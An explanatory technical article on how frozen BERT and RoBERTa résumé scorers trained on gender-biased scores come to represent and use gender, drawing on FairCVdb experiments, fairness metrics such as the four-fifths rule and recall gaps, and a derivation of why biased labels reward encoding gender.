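# Probing BERT and RoBERTa for gender and occupation when gender was not a training target

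## Encoders, hidden states and biased labels

Probing tests what information a language model's internal vectors contain. In research on automated hiring, that information is often gender. Researchers take a model trained to score résumés or predict people's occupations, without gender as a target, and check whether a simple classifier can still recover each person's gender from the model's vectors. Much of this research uses BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 variant from Facebook and the University of Washington. Both are encoders, which turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text.

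### From a biography to a vector

A one-sentence biography might read, "She is a licensed accountant with ten years of experience in tax." A tokeniser first cuts it into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT). Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces. If every word here has its own entry, the twelve words and the full stop give thirteen tokens. The tokeniser then adds a classification token at the front and a separator at the end, which makes fifteen. Each token enters the model as 768 numbers, the sum of a vector for the token itself, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to.

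Twelve layers then process these numbers in turn. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens, to the left and to the right, so the vector for "accountant" comes to depend partly on "She". A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes for a token. For this sentence, the model produces 15 × 12 × 768 numbers, or 138,240. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base model with these dimensions and about 110 million parameters, and a large model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

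BERT learned its parameters from books and Wikipedia, without human labels. For its main task, the training procedure picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals. In a second task, the model predicted whether one passage followed another in the source document. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture and the token-prediction task but dropped the next-passage task. It also picked new tokens to predict each time a text was repeated, enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 entries, and trained on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT.

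Neither task has gender as a target, but blank-filling probably rewards keeping track of it. A model filling in a missing "her" late in a biography will do better if the vectors there still carry information from the "She" at the start.

A classifier that scores a résumé needs one vector for the whole text. Some researchers use the last layer's hidden state for the classification token, which is the first token in the input, and others average the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, because it was trained only on next-sentence prediction. RoBERTa was pre-trained without that task, so its first token's vector lacks even that training. If a probe fails to find gender in the first token's vector of an encoder that has not been fine-tuned,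 the choice of vector may therefore be the reason.

### Three ways to use an encoder

A result "for BERT" can come from any of three set-ups, and they license different conclusions.

In the simplest setup, the researcher runs a biography through the pre-trained encoder and collects the hidden states, without training the encoder on résumés or occupations. Any gender information a probe finds in those states therefore comes from pre-training.

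A developer can also freeze the encoder and train new layers on top of it. The résumé scorer in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) works this way. It averages the encoder's output into one vector of 768 numbers, passes it through new layers of 300 and 20 units, joins the result to a list of the candidate's competencies (education, experience and so on) and computes a score. Training adjusts only the new layers, so BERT's hidden states for the accountant's biography are the same before and after, whichever scores the developer trains on. If gender becomes more prominent in such a system, it does so in the new layers, and it would be a mistake to report that training on the scores changed BERT.

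Fine-tuning changes BERT. The developer adds an output layer and trains it together with every parameter of the encoder, so the hidden states at all twelve layers can change. Learning to predict occupations can strengthen or weaken the encoder's own representation of gender only if the encoder is fine-tuned.

A frozen encoder can perform almost as well as a fine-tuned one. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The fine-tuned base model had an F1 score of 96.4 out of 100. A frozen model with a small trainable network on top scored 96.1 when that network received the last four layers together, and 94.9 when it received only the last. So a frozen encoder already holds most of the information that task needs, and some of it is easier to extract from below the top layer. Whether this is also true for gender would need to be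 tested separately.

### Probes, proxies and biased labels

A probe is a small classifier trained on fixed hidden states to predict a property, here gender or occupation. Suppose a researcher has text vectors for several thousand biographies and knows each subject's gender. The researcher trains the probe on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. If it does much better than guessing, the vectors contain gender information that this kind of classifier can extract. This does not show that the résumé scorer uses that information, because a model can encode gender in its hidden states without using it to produce its output. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from telling the two situations apart.

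Gender is a protected attribute, meaning that decisions should not depend on it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) explains that leaving such an attribute out of the input, a strategy known as "fairness through unawareness", fails because other features also encode it. These features, called proxies, may be single items, such as a name on a résumé, or combinations of items that each reveal little on their own. If the accountant's biography had mentioned a women's college, deleting "She" would have done very little to hide her gender.

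*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) draws a comparison with orchestras, which improved the gender diversity of their players by holding auditions behind a curtain. The jury could still hear the candidates' shoes, so it became common to roll out a carpet as well. Removing names and pronouns from a biography is like putting up the curtain, but the remaining proxies can still reveal gender, as the sound of the shoes did.

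A proxy is most harmful when combined with a biased label, a training target that is systematically lower or higher for one group than merit warrants. Suppose two equally qualified accountants both merit a score of 0.70, but human annotators gave the man 0.70 and the woman 0.60. To learn to reproduce this gap, a model needs something in the input that distinguishes the woman from the man.

Ceccon and colleagues tested how such problems combine by planting them in the training data of five tabular and two medical-image datasets and measuring fairness on clean test data. Biased labels together with proxies were far more harmful than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group, the explanation policy documents and the press tend to favour. None of the seven datasets consists of text, so the finding is only suggestive for résumés.

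The best-known real case is a résumé model that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had been building the software since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), and in 2015 it emerged that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, names two of the proxies that lowered ratings: the word "women's" in a résumé and attendance at certain women's colleges. The case shows that a model can penalise women through proxies, but these accounts do not separate the effect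 of having few women in the data from the effect of past decisions that rated women too low.

All of this work relies on a recorded gender for each person, and the datasets record it as one of two values. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected online biographies written in the third person and took the subject's gender from the pronouns. They acknowledge that this "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". The scheme has no label for a person whose biography uses "they". The pronoun also may not be the subject's own choice, since someone else may have written the text. Peña and colleagues code men as 0 and women as 1. They expect their work to extend to other definitions of gender, but their experiments do not test this.

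Taking the gender label from the pronoun also means that a biography with its pronouns intact contains the answer, so a probe's score of close to 100% on such texts shows little.

### Measuring what comes out

Probes examine hidden states. To find out whether a model treats women and men differently, researchers measure its outputs.

The simplest measure for a résumé scorer is the ratio of women to men in a shortlist. If a list of 100 candidates has 40 women and 60 men, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. Peña and colleagues shortlist the 500 candidates with the highest predicted scores. They divide the smaller share by the larger, so a list with more women than men also has a ratio below 1 in their results.

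They compare this ratio with the four-fifths rule, a threshold from US employment regulation. Under the rule, the selection rate for any sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A lower figure is a warning sign but does not by itself prove discrimination. The ratio of selection rates can differ from the ratio of head counts. If 200 women and 100 men apply and 40 of each make the shortlist, the head-count ratio is 1.0, but the selection rates are 20% and 40%, so the rule's ratio is 0.5. Peña and colleagues can use head counts because their data contain equal numbers of women and men.

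The rule's legal standing has become uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. That opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for unequal outcomes, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, 0.8 remains a convenient threshold for comparing models.

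A shortlist ratio takes no account of who deserved a place, and recall by gender does. Suppose 50 women and 50 men merit a place on the list, and the model's list includes 30 of those women and 45 of those men. Recall is then 60% for women and 90% for men. The fairness criterion called equality of opportunity requires the two figures to be the same:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1, y = 1)

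Here z is the candidate's gender, y is 1 for a candidate who merits a place, and ŷ is 1 for a candidate whom the model shortlists. A list with equal numbers of women and men can still fail this test if it includes women who don't merit a place and leaves out women who do. Applying the test requires knowing who merits a place. Peña and colleagues know this because their synthetic résumés come with a blind score, computed without demographic information. Real hiring records seldom include such a clean measure of merit.

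For models that predict occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues apply the same idea to one occupation at a time. The true-positive rate for female surgeons is the proportion of them whom the model correctly classifies as surgeons, and the true-positive-rate gap is the women's rate minus the men's:

Gap = P(Ŷ = surgeon | woman, surgeon) − P(Ŷ = surgeon | man, surgeon)

If the model recognises 70 of 100 female surgeons and 80 of 100 male ones, the gap is −10 percentage points. The biographies state their subjects' occupations, presumably correctly in most cases, but a gap can appear even without biased labels.

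A gap of that size can worsen an existing gender imbalance. If 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the model correctly identifies 70% of the women and 80% of the men, it identifies 140 women and 640 men. Women then make up 20% of the surgeons but only 18% of those correctly identified. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that a gender's share shrinks in this way whenever it is in the minority in an occupation and also has the lower true-positive rate. A recruiter who uses such a model to search for surgeons therefore starts from a pool with proportionally fewer women than the profession.

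## A résumé scorer that learned gender from biased scores

In 2025 Peña and colleagues built four résumé scorers with the same architecture, two on a frozen BERT and two on a frozen RoBERTa. For each encoder, one scorer learned from fair scores and the other from scores that disadvantaged women. None of the four had the candidate's gender as an input or training target. Even so, the two scorers trained on biased scores gave women less than a third of the places on a shortlist, while the other two gave them slightly more than half.

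### The profiles and their blind scores

The scorers learned from FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic résumé profiles. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group took real biographies from the *Bias in Bios* collection and added a face photograph and invented qualifications to each. The 2025 scorers do not use the photographs.

The biographies cover ten occupations in four sectors:

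- journalism and audiovisual work (journalists, photographers and filmmakers)
- administration and law (attorneys and accountants)
- healthcare (surgeons, nurses and physicians)
- education (professors and teachers)

Each sector has 6,000 profiles, half of them women's, but the occupations within a sector may not be balanced. If most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men, the word "nurse" is a proxy for gender even though the sector is not.

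The group dropped the first sentence of every biography because it contains the person's name and occupation. The remaining text still contains plenty of gender information. For example, one accountant's text in the 2025 paper begins, "Licensed in Texas, her experience includes a 10-month assignment". The dataset also has a version of each biography without names, pronouns and other explicit gender words, but the four baseline scorers use the original version.

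The invented qualifications consist of seven competencies: education, previous experience, availability, a recommendation letter and the candidate's level in three languages. Each is a number between 0 and 1. The blind score is a weighted sum:

T = α₁x₁ + … + α₇x₇ + α_S·S + β

Here x₁ to x₇ are the competencies, and the α's are weights that the group set by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. S is how well the candidate's sector suits the job. It takes one of four values from 0.25 to 1, which the group assigned to the sectors only for the experiment. β is a little random noise, so two candidates with identical qualifications can have slightly different scores. The formula does not include gender.

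The 2025 scorers receive the seven competencies as numbers, but not S. To predict the blind score well, they must infer the sector from the biography, so the text has a legitimate use even when the scores are fair.

### The size of the gender penalty

The researchers produced the biased scores by lowering women's scores and leaving the competencies unchanged. The 2023 paper calls this a "penalty factor" on the female group but gives no value for it. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of the data, which had twelve competencies and no biographies. It uses the same term, also without a value, and does not specify whether the researchers subtracted the factor or multiplied by it.

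*Symbolic AI for XAI* (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure for the gender penalty. The paper shares two authors with *Bias in Multimodal AI* and uses the same early data. Its gender-biased score adds 0.2 to the weighted sum for men and nothing for women. This is a bonus for men rather than a penalty for women, but the effect on the ranking is the same. A man with a blind score of 0.55 would get 0.75 and overtake a woman with 0.70. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 paper confirms that the later data kept this value, so 0.2 is only the best available estimate of the penalty.

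Ortega and colleagues also noticed that two of the twelve competencies, one of them a language skill, seemed to matter more when the scores had a gender bias. The dataset's creators confirmed that they had added a random perturbation linking these attributes to gender. If a similar link survived in the later version, a scorer could pick up some information about gender from the competencies without the text.

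### How the text enters the score

The trained layers of 300 and 20 units process only the text. The competencies join just before the single output unit, which computes:

ŷ = σ(w·h + v·x + b)

In this formula, h is the list of 20 numbers computed from the text, x is the list of seven competencies, w and v are learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The biography affects the score only through one number, w·h. Because the weights v are the same for everybody, any difference in predicted score between two candidates with identical competencies comes from their biographies.

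The two layers and the output unit have about 237,000 parameters, roughly 0.2% of the 110 million in the frozen BERT. Peña and colleagues trained them for ten passes over the data, in batches of 32, to minimise the root mean squared error between predicted and target scores. They used the standard split of FairCVdb, with 19,200 profiles for training and 4,800 held out. All the results below come from the held-out profiles.

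### The shortlists

Each scorer shortlisted 500 of the held-out candidates. For the recall figures, the blind scores determine who merited a place.

| Encoder | Training scores | Women on shortlist | Ratio | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Blind | 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| BERT | Biased | 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | Blind | 52.2% | 0.916 | 74.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |
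| RoBERTa | Biased | 33.0% | 0.493 | 83.6% | 56.0% | 69.8% |

The paper's text differs from its table in two minor places, neither of which affects the main result. The text describes the BERT shortlist under blind scores as perfectly equal, but the table lists 257 women and 243 men. It also puts the recall gap under blind scores below three points for both encoders, but the gap for RoBERTa is 3.2 points.

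Chance can explain the slight surplus of women under blind scores. In 95% of random draws of 500 names from a balanced pool of 4,800, the share of women would be within about four points of 50%. The blind-score shares of 51.4% and 52.2% are well inside that range, while the biased-score shares of 30.6% and 33.0% are far outside it. The paper reports only one trained scorer for each row, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary with different random starting weights. That variation is unlikely to explain a drop of about 20 points with both encoders.

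The distributions of men's and women's predicted scores also moved apart. Peña and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It rose from 0.008 to 0.310 for BERT and from 0.012 to 0.339 for RoBERTa.

The published recall percentages fit a group of 500 deserving candidates, 250 women and 250 men. The BERT scorer selected 199 of those women and 192 of those men when trained on blind scores, but 137 women and 219 men when trained on biased scores. So 62 deserving women lost their places, and only 27 deserving men gained one. The rest of the women's lost places went to undeserving candidates, nearly all of them men.

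The women who reached the biased shortlist had met a higher standard than the men. With BERT, 137 of the 153 women on it (90%) deserved to be there, compared with 219 of the 347 men (63%). With RoBERTa, the figures were 85% and 62%. Under blind scores, BERT's rates were almost equal, at 77% for women and 79% for men. An employer using the biased scorer would treat women unfairly and also end up with a weaker shortlist.

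Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, found the same effect independently. They trained their own scorers on FairCVdb's gender-biased scores, again with frozen encoders and averaged outputs, and shortlisted 100 candidates instead of 500. The shortlist included 21 women with BERT and 23 with RoBERTa, for women-to-men ratios of 0.266 and 0.299. Although they chose their training settings partly to keep men's and women's score distributions close, these ratios are even lower than those of Peña and colleagues. The shorter list probably accounts for much of the difference, since a fixed penalty excludes a larger share of women near the top of a ranking, where few candidates score far above the cutoff. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did not train scorers on blind scores, so their experiment repeats only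 the biased half of the comparison.

### Ruling out the competencies

The shortlists show that the biased scorers treated women and men differently. The perturbation that Ortega and colleagues describe is a specific reason to check whether the competencies explain this difference before concluding that the scorers used gender information from the biographies.

As a control, Peña and colleagues trained a scorer in *Bias in Multimodal AI* on gender-biased scores, with competencies as its only input. Its predicted scores had almost the same distribution for men and women. It also fitted its targets worse than any other scorer in the study, as one would expect if nothing in its input revealed who had received the penalty. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) reports shortlists of 100 for the same kinds of scorer. With competencies alone, the shortlist had almost equal numbers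 of men and women. Adding gender as an input produced a gap of 74 percentage points (87 men and 13 women). Adding a face photograph instead produced a gap of 54 points.

Those controls used the early data with twelve competencies. *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) provides the most direct check for the version with biographies. It trained separate scorers on the structured data, the text and the photographs. When trained on gender-biased scores, the scorer with only structured data gave men and women closely matching score distributions, while the scorer with only text favoured men. Peña and colleagues had found something similar in the 2023 paper. They trained a scorer on biased scores, using the competencies together with biographies and face data from which they had removed gender information, and then probed one of its layers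 for gender. The best of three probes was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the seven competencies can have contributed very little information about gender.

Since the competencies don't explain the lower scores for women, the difference must come from the text. The two BERT scorers had the same architecture, biographies and competencies, but were trained on different scores. The biography affects the score only through w·h, so gender information from the text must have reached the output by making w·h lower for women than for men, on average, after training on biased scores.

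Most of the gap depended on explicit gender words like "she" and "her". When Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained scorers on the biographies without such words, the ratio rose to 0.724 with both encoders, or 42 women in the top 100. Part of the gap may well come from subtler proxies for gender, such as being a nurse, and the remaining shortfall is consistent with this. Peña and colleagues also brought their shortlists back to near equality by masking names and words that their scorers relied on.

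### Maps of the 300-number layer

The shortlists show only the scorer's outputs. To see what had changed inside it, Peña and colleagues made two-dimensional maps from the 300 numbers that the first trained layer computes for each held-out biography. They did this only for BERT.

They used t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It tries to place points on a plane so that close neighbours among the original vectors remain close neighbours on the map. For every pair of vectors, it first turns distance into a probability that one would pick the other as a neighbour:

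p(j|i) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two of the 300-number vectors. The width σᵢ adapts to how crowded the area around xᵢ is, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The method defines probabilities in a similar way for positions on the map, then moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. It uses no labels, and Peña and colleagues coloured the finished maps once by gender and once by sector.

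After training on blind scores, the points formed clusters by sector, with women and men mixed together. That fits the scoring formula, since sector is the only part of it that the scorer has to get from the text. After training on biased scores, the sector clusters disappeared, and most of the map consisted of two regions, one for each gender. The layer had learned to separate women from men because gender helped predict the biased scores, even though gender was not a training target.

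The maps show which differences dominate the distances between vectors, not how much information the vectors contain. A probe can reliably detect a difference that is too small to see on a map. Suppose one of the 300 units averages 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each group, while the other 299 units vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared distance between two randomly chosen people is then about 24, and a difference in gender adds 0.01 to it. A t-SNE map would show women and men thoroughly mixed, but a probe that checked whether this one unit was above 0.55 would almost never be wrong.

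If training on biased scores spreads the same difference over a hundred units and widens it, the map could split into two regions even though a probe that was already almost perfect would do no better than before. The change in the maps is therefore good evidence that gender became more prominent in the layer, but weak evidence about how much easier gender became to extract.

For this reason, Peña and colleagues go too far when they write that the blind scorer's representations "ignore gender information". The vectors that entered the layer contained a lot of it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained a gender classifier on averaged BERT outputs for the original biographies, together with the structured data, and it was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.9% for RoBERTa. Because the encoder stayed frozen, the trained layers received the same 768 numbers for each biography under both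 kinds of scores. A layer with 300 units can pass on much of that gender information, whether or not it is needed to predict the score.

Likewise, the biased scorer probably still represented sector after the sector clusters disappeared, but in a form that no longer dominated the distances. The biased scores still depended on sector, and the scorer still found 71.2% of the deserving candidates.

A trained probe would measure how easily gender can be extracted from this layer, which the maps cannot show, but the 2025 paper reports no probe results for it. The closest results are in the 2023 paper, where Peña and colleagues trained three kinds of gender probe on a layer of their earlier scorer. The probes were right 62% to 65% of the time when the scorer had been trained on blind scores, and 86% to 90% of the time when it had been trained on biased scores. Gender was therefore much easier to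 extract after training on biased scores, though training on blind scores had not removed it entirely. But the earlier scorer used face photographs as well as text, and it processed the biographies with a small recurrent network instead of BERT, so these percentages cannot substitute for probe results on the 2025 paper's layer.

All the text information in the final score has to pass through the 300-number layer, so the gender information behind the unequal shortlists must have been there. This holds for RoBERTa as well as BERT, although Peña and colleagues drew no map for RoBERTa. A balanced shortlist would not show that the layer lacked gender information, because the layer could contain plenty that the output unit does not use. How much the blind scorer's layer contained remains unknown. Peña and colleagues attached a gender classifier to this layer in a later experiment, but they used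 it to train gender information out of the scorer and did not report its accuracy.

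## Why biased labels make a model represent gender

Gender information helped the scorers trained on biased scores match their targets. A short derivation shows how much it can help and how much of the original penalty should reappear in a scorer's output.

### The best prediction of a lowered score

Let Y be a candidate's merit score. Suppose that annotators lower it by d for every woman and leave men's scores alone, so the training target is

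Y′ = Y − d·W

where W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The model does not receive W. It receives some representation R of the candidate, such as the 768 numbers from a frozen BERT together with the seven competencies.

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average target among all candidates who share the same R, written E[Y′ | R]. An average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So the best prediction is

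E[Y′ | R] = E[Y | R] − d·P(woman | R)

The first term is what a scorer trained on fair scores would compute. The second is d times the probability that the biography's subject is a woman. The model is not trained to predict that probability, but it cannot reach the lowest possible error without computing it or something equivalent. The result still holds if the penalty varies from woman to woman, as long as it averages d and the variation does not depend on anything in R.

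The model learns this term because leaving it out produces errors. Suppose d = 0.1, there are equal numbers of women and men, and the scorer already predicts merit well but treats both genders alike. It minimizes its error by subtracting 0.05 from everybody's score, which leaves its predictions 0.05 too high for the average woman and 0.05 too low for the average man. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce these errors, so it lowers the score for text features that are more common in women's biographies. It also changes the layer below so that those features have a larger effect. With fair scores and no difference in merit between women and men, the errors would average zero for both genders, and gradient descent would have no such error to reduce.

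The score gap between equally qualified women and men depends on how well R reveals gender. If the biographies contain "she" and "her", P(woman | R) might average 0.98 for women and 0.02 for men. The gap is then 0.1 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.096, nearly the full penalty of 0.1. If only weak proxies remain and the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, the gap is 0.03. Women then lose 0.065 on average and men lose 0.035, because R doesn't identify gender precisely enough for the penalty to fall only on women.

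Compared with subtracting 0.05 from everybody, using gender lowers the mean squared error by d² times the variance of P(woman | R) across candidates. The reduction is 0.0024 in the first case and 0.00075 in the second. If the scorer's typical error from other sources is 0.05, or 0.0025 when squared, ignoring clear gender cues would almost double its squared error. Because the reduction depends on d², halving the penalty cuts it to a quarter. A scorer trained on few examples may therefore not fully learn a small penalty.

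If Peña and colleagues multiplied women's scores by 1 − c instead of subtracting a penalty, the second term becomes c·E[Y·W | R]. When R makes it obvious that a candidate is a woman, this term is c times her expected merit, so the best-qualified women lose the most. The scorer needs gender information under either kind of penalty.

Ceccon and colleagues found the same dependence on proxies in experiments with yes-or-no labels. They flipped favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, and separately measured how well the other features predicted group membership. For this they used the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (guessing gives 50%).

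| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for the attribute | True-positive-rate gap, original labels | Gap, all favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 93% | 8 points | 55 points |
| NIH (chest images), gender | 99.8% | 1 point | 48 points |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 68% | 5 points | 9 points |
| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 69% | 17 points | 15 points |

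The datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so the table alone is weak evidence. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time, from Adult and Folktables, and the effect of the flipped labels weakened in both. In Folktables, flipping labels lowered the true-positive rate of the advantaged group as well, as one would expect if the model could not precisely distinguish the two groups.

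### A test on master's applications

The gap of 0.096 compares different people, and real women and men may also differ in experience or choice of career. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a version of the result that compares each application with itself. They borrow the design of correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a signal such as the name. The bias of a model h is the average difference between its scores for a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the same application:

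bias(h) = E[h(male version) − h(female version)]

Suppose the labelling process adds B to each true score, with an average of B_m for men and B_f for women. Let π be the probability that an applicant is a man, given the representation R. Their Proposition 2 then states:

bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + (B_m − B_f) × E[π(male version) − π(female version)]

The last factor measures how strongly R encodes the gender cues that differ between the versions. It is 0 if the edits leave π unchanged and 1 if they change π from 0 to 1.

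The proposition assumes that B is independent of everything in the application once gender is fixed. An evaluator would violate this assumption by marking women down more for engineering than for nursing, or by penalising only women who mention children. Representing gender would still help a model in such cases, probably in combination with those details, but the formula would no longer give the size of the bias.

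Isley and colleagues measured the encoding factor on real documents, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then injected bias by adding a random amount with mean b to each man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same mean from each woman's. The average injected gap between men and women is therefore 2b.

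They turned résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, added some structured data that excluded gender, and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small. To make the two versions of each application, they used language models to swap pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered organisations. They replaced the applicant's name with that of a random past applicant of the appropriate gender from the same country.

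A regression trained to predict gender from the original vectors had an AUC of 99.6%. The encoding factor was 0.91, and the bias with true labels was −0.64 points (±0.56), which favours women. At b = 1 the predicted bias is

−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18 points

Changing only the gender cues from female to male would raise an application's score by 1.18 points on average. The two influences cancel at b ≈ 0.35, and at b = 2.5 the predicted advantage for men is 3.91 points, more than half the range that contains most of the scores. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women admitted would fall steeply as b grew and be effectively zero at b = 2.5, and the average true score of the admitted class would fall too.

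The measured bias broadly followed these predictions. This is unsurprising, because the injected bias satisfies the assumption by construction and ridge regression is linear in its labels, so the formula holds almost exactly. The 0.91 is more informative because it shows that a model trained on ordinary application documents can reproduce nearly all of a gender penalty in its labels. However, that result comes from a single programme and an embedding model other than BERT or RoBERTa.

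A second, open-source embedding model had an almost equally high gender AUC, 98.2%, but an encoding factor of only 0.67, so each extra point of b would add 1.34 points of bias instead of 1.82. Two encoders with similar AUCs can transmit quite different amounts of bias because the AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks people, while the encoding factor depends on how far its estimated probabilities move when the cues change.

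### Using gender when the labels are fair

A model can have a reason to use gender even when its labels are unbiased. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) separates the features that determine the target from those that reveal a sensitive attribute, such as gender. If the features that determine the target relate to it in the same way in every group, a model that has all of them gains nothing from features that reveal gender. Real representations may lack some of the features that determine the target, in which case gender could help the model predict it.

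Suppose admissions officers fairly award one point for public service, which 60% of women and 40% of men in the pool have done. Suppose also that the representation encodes gender but not public service. The best prediction adds 0.6 points for every woman and 0.4 for every man. Changing an application's cues from female to male would lower its predicted score by 0.2 points, although the officers paid no attention to gender. If the representation included public service, gender would not improve the prediction.

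Isley and colleagues state this for linear models in Proposition 3. The bias equals s·α, where s is the average change in the representation between the female and male versions, and α is the list of regression coefficients. It is nonzero whenever the features that shift with gender also affect the predicted score and their effects don't cancel out. An omitted feature that correlates with gender can cause this.

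This may explain the baseline of −0.64 points. When the researchers used a broader set of features, including information on past performance that the embeddings capture poorly, the bias almost disappeared. Adjusted for the criteria the officers consider relevant, men's actual scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the officers probably did not favour women, and the regression was using gender as a substitute for something missing from the embeddings.

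The same possibility makes Amazon's abandoned résumé tool harder to interpret. People usually attribute its penalty on the word "women's" to biased past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that a model would behave similarly if its inputs omitted job-relevant features that correlate with gender. According to Dastin, Amazon's team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

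Both explanations fit those facts. A list of terms can easily miss how good someone is at a job, and past decisions may well have been unfair. The report does not specify whether the models learned from hiring decisions, recruiters' ratings or just the typical content of past résumés, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It also describes a tool that often recommended unqualified candidates and produced almost random results, which suggests that the models lacked a lot of relevant information.

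The effect of using gender on accuracy depends on which of the two causes is present. If the labels are fair but a feature is omitted, using gender improves predictions of merit on average, though it misjudges individuals such as the man who did public service. If the labels are biased, using gender improves the fit to the labels but can make predictions of merit worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that, for models linear in an extra feature, leaving that feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs when the other features are held fixed.

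Their main example uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders' crimes. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on offending, adding it to a model makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

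In the résumé example with d = 0.1, a scorer with perfect information about merit and gender can match the biased labels exactly, but its mean squared error against true merit is then 0.005. A scorer with the same information about merit but none about gender has an error of 0.0025 against both the biased labels and true merit. On FairCVdb, the scorers trained on biased scores found fewer deserving candidates.

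### What training can change in a layer

Biased labels cannot give a layer information about gender that its input lacks. Write G for gender, X for the input and f(X) for what the layer computes from it. Mutual information, I, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when another is known. The data-processing inequality then states:

I(G; f(X)) ≤ I(G; X)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to BERT. It shows that if no two sentences produce identical vectors, the vectors for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. Averaging those vectors, or passing them through 300 units, can lose information but cannot add any. The biased scores influence the layer's weights, but for a new candidate the layer still works only from the text. If a biography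 contains no clue to its subject's gender, training on biased scores will not reveal it.

Training can, however, make gender easier to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In principle an intercepted message contains everything in the original, but a reader with limited computing power can use it only after decryption. They define the information that a restricted family of classifiers V can use as

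I_V(X → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G | X)

where H_V(G | X) is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in V can achieve with X, and H_V(G) is the lowest it can achieve without X. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the transformation creates no new information but can make what was already there more usable.

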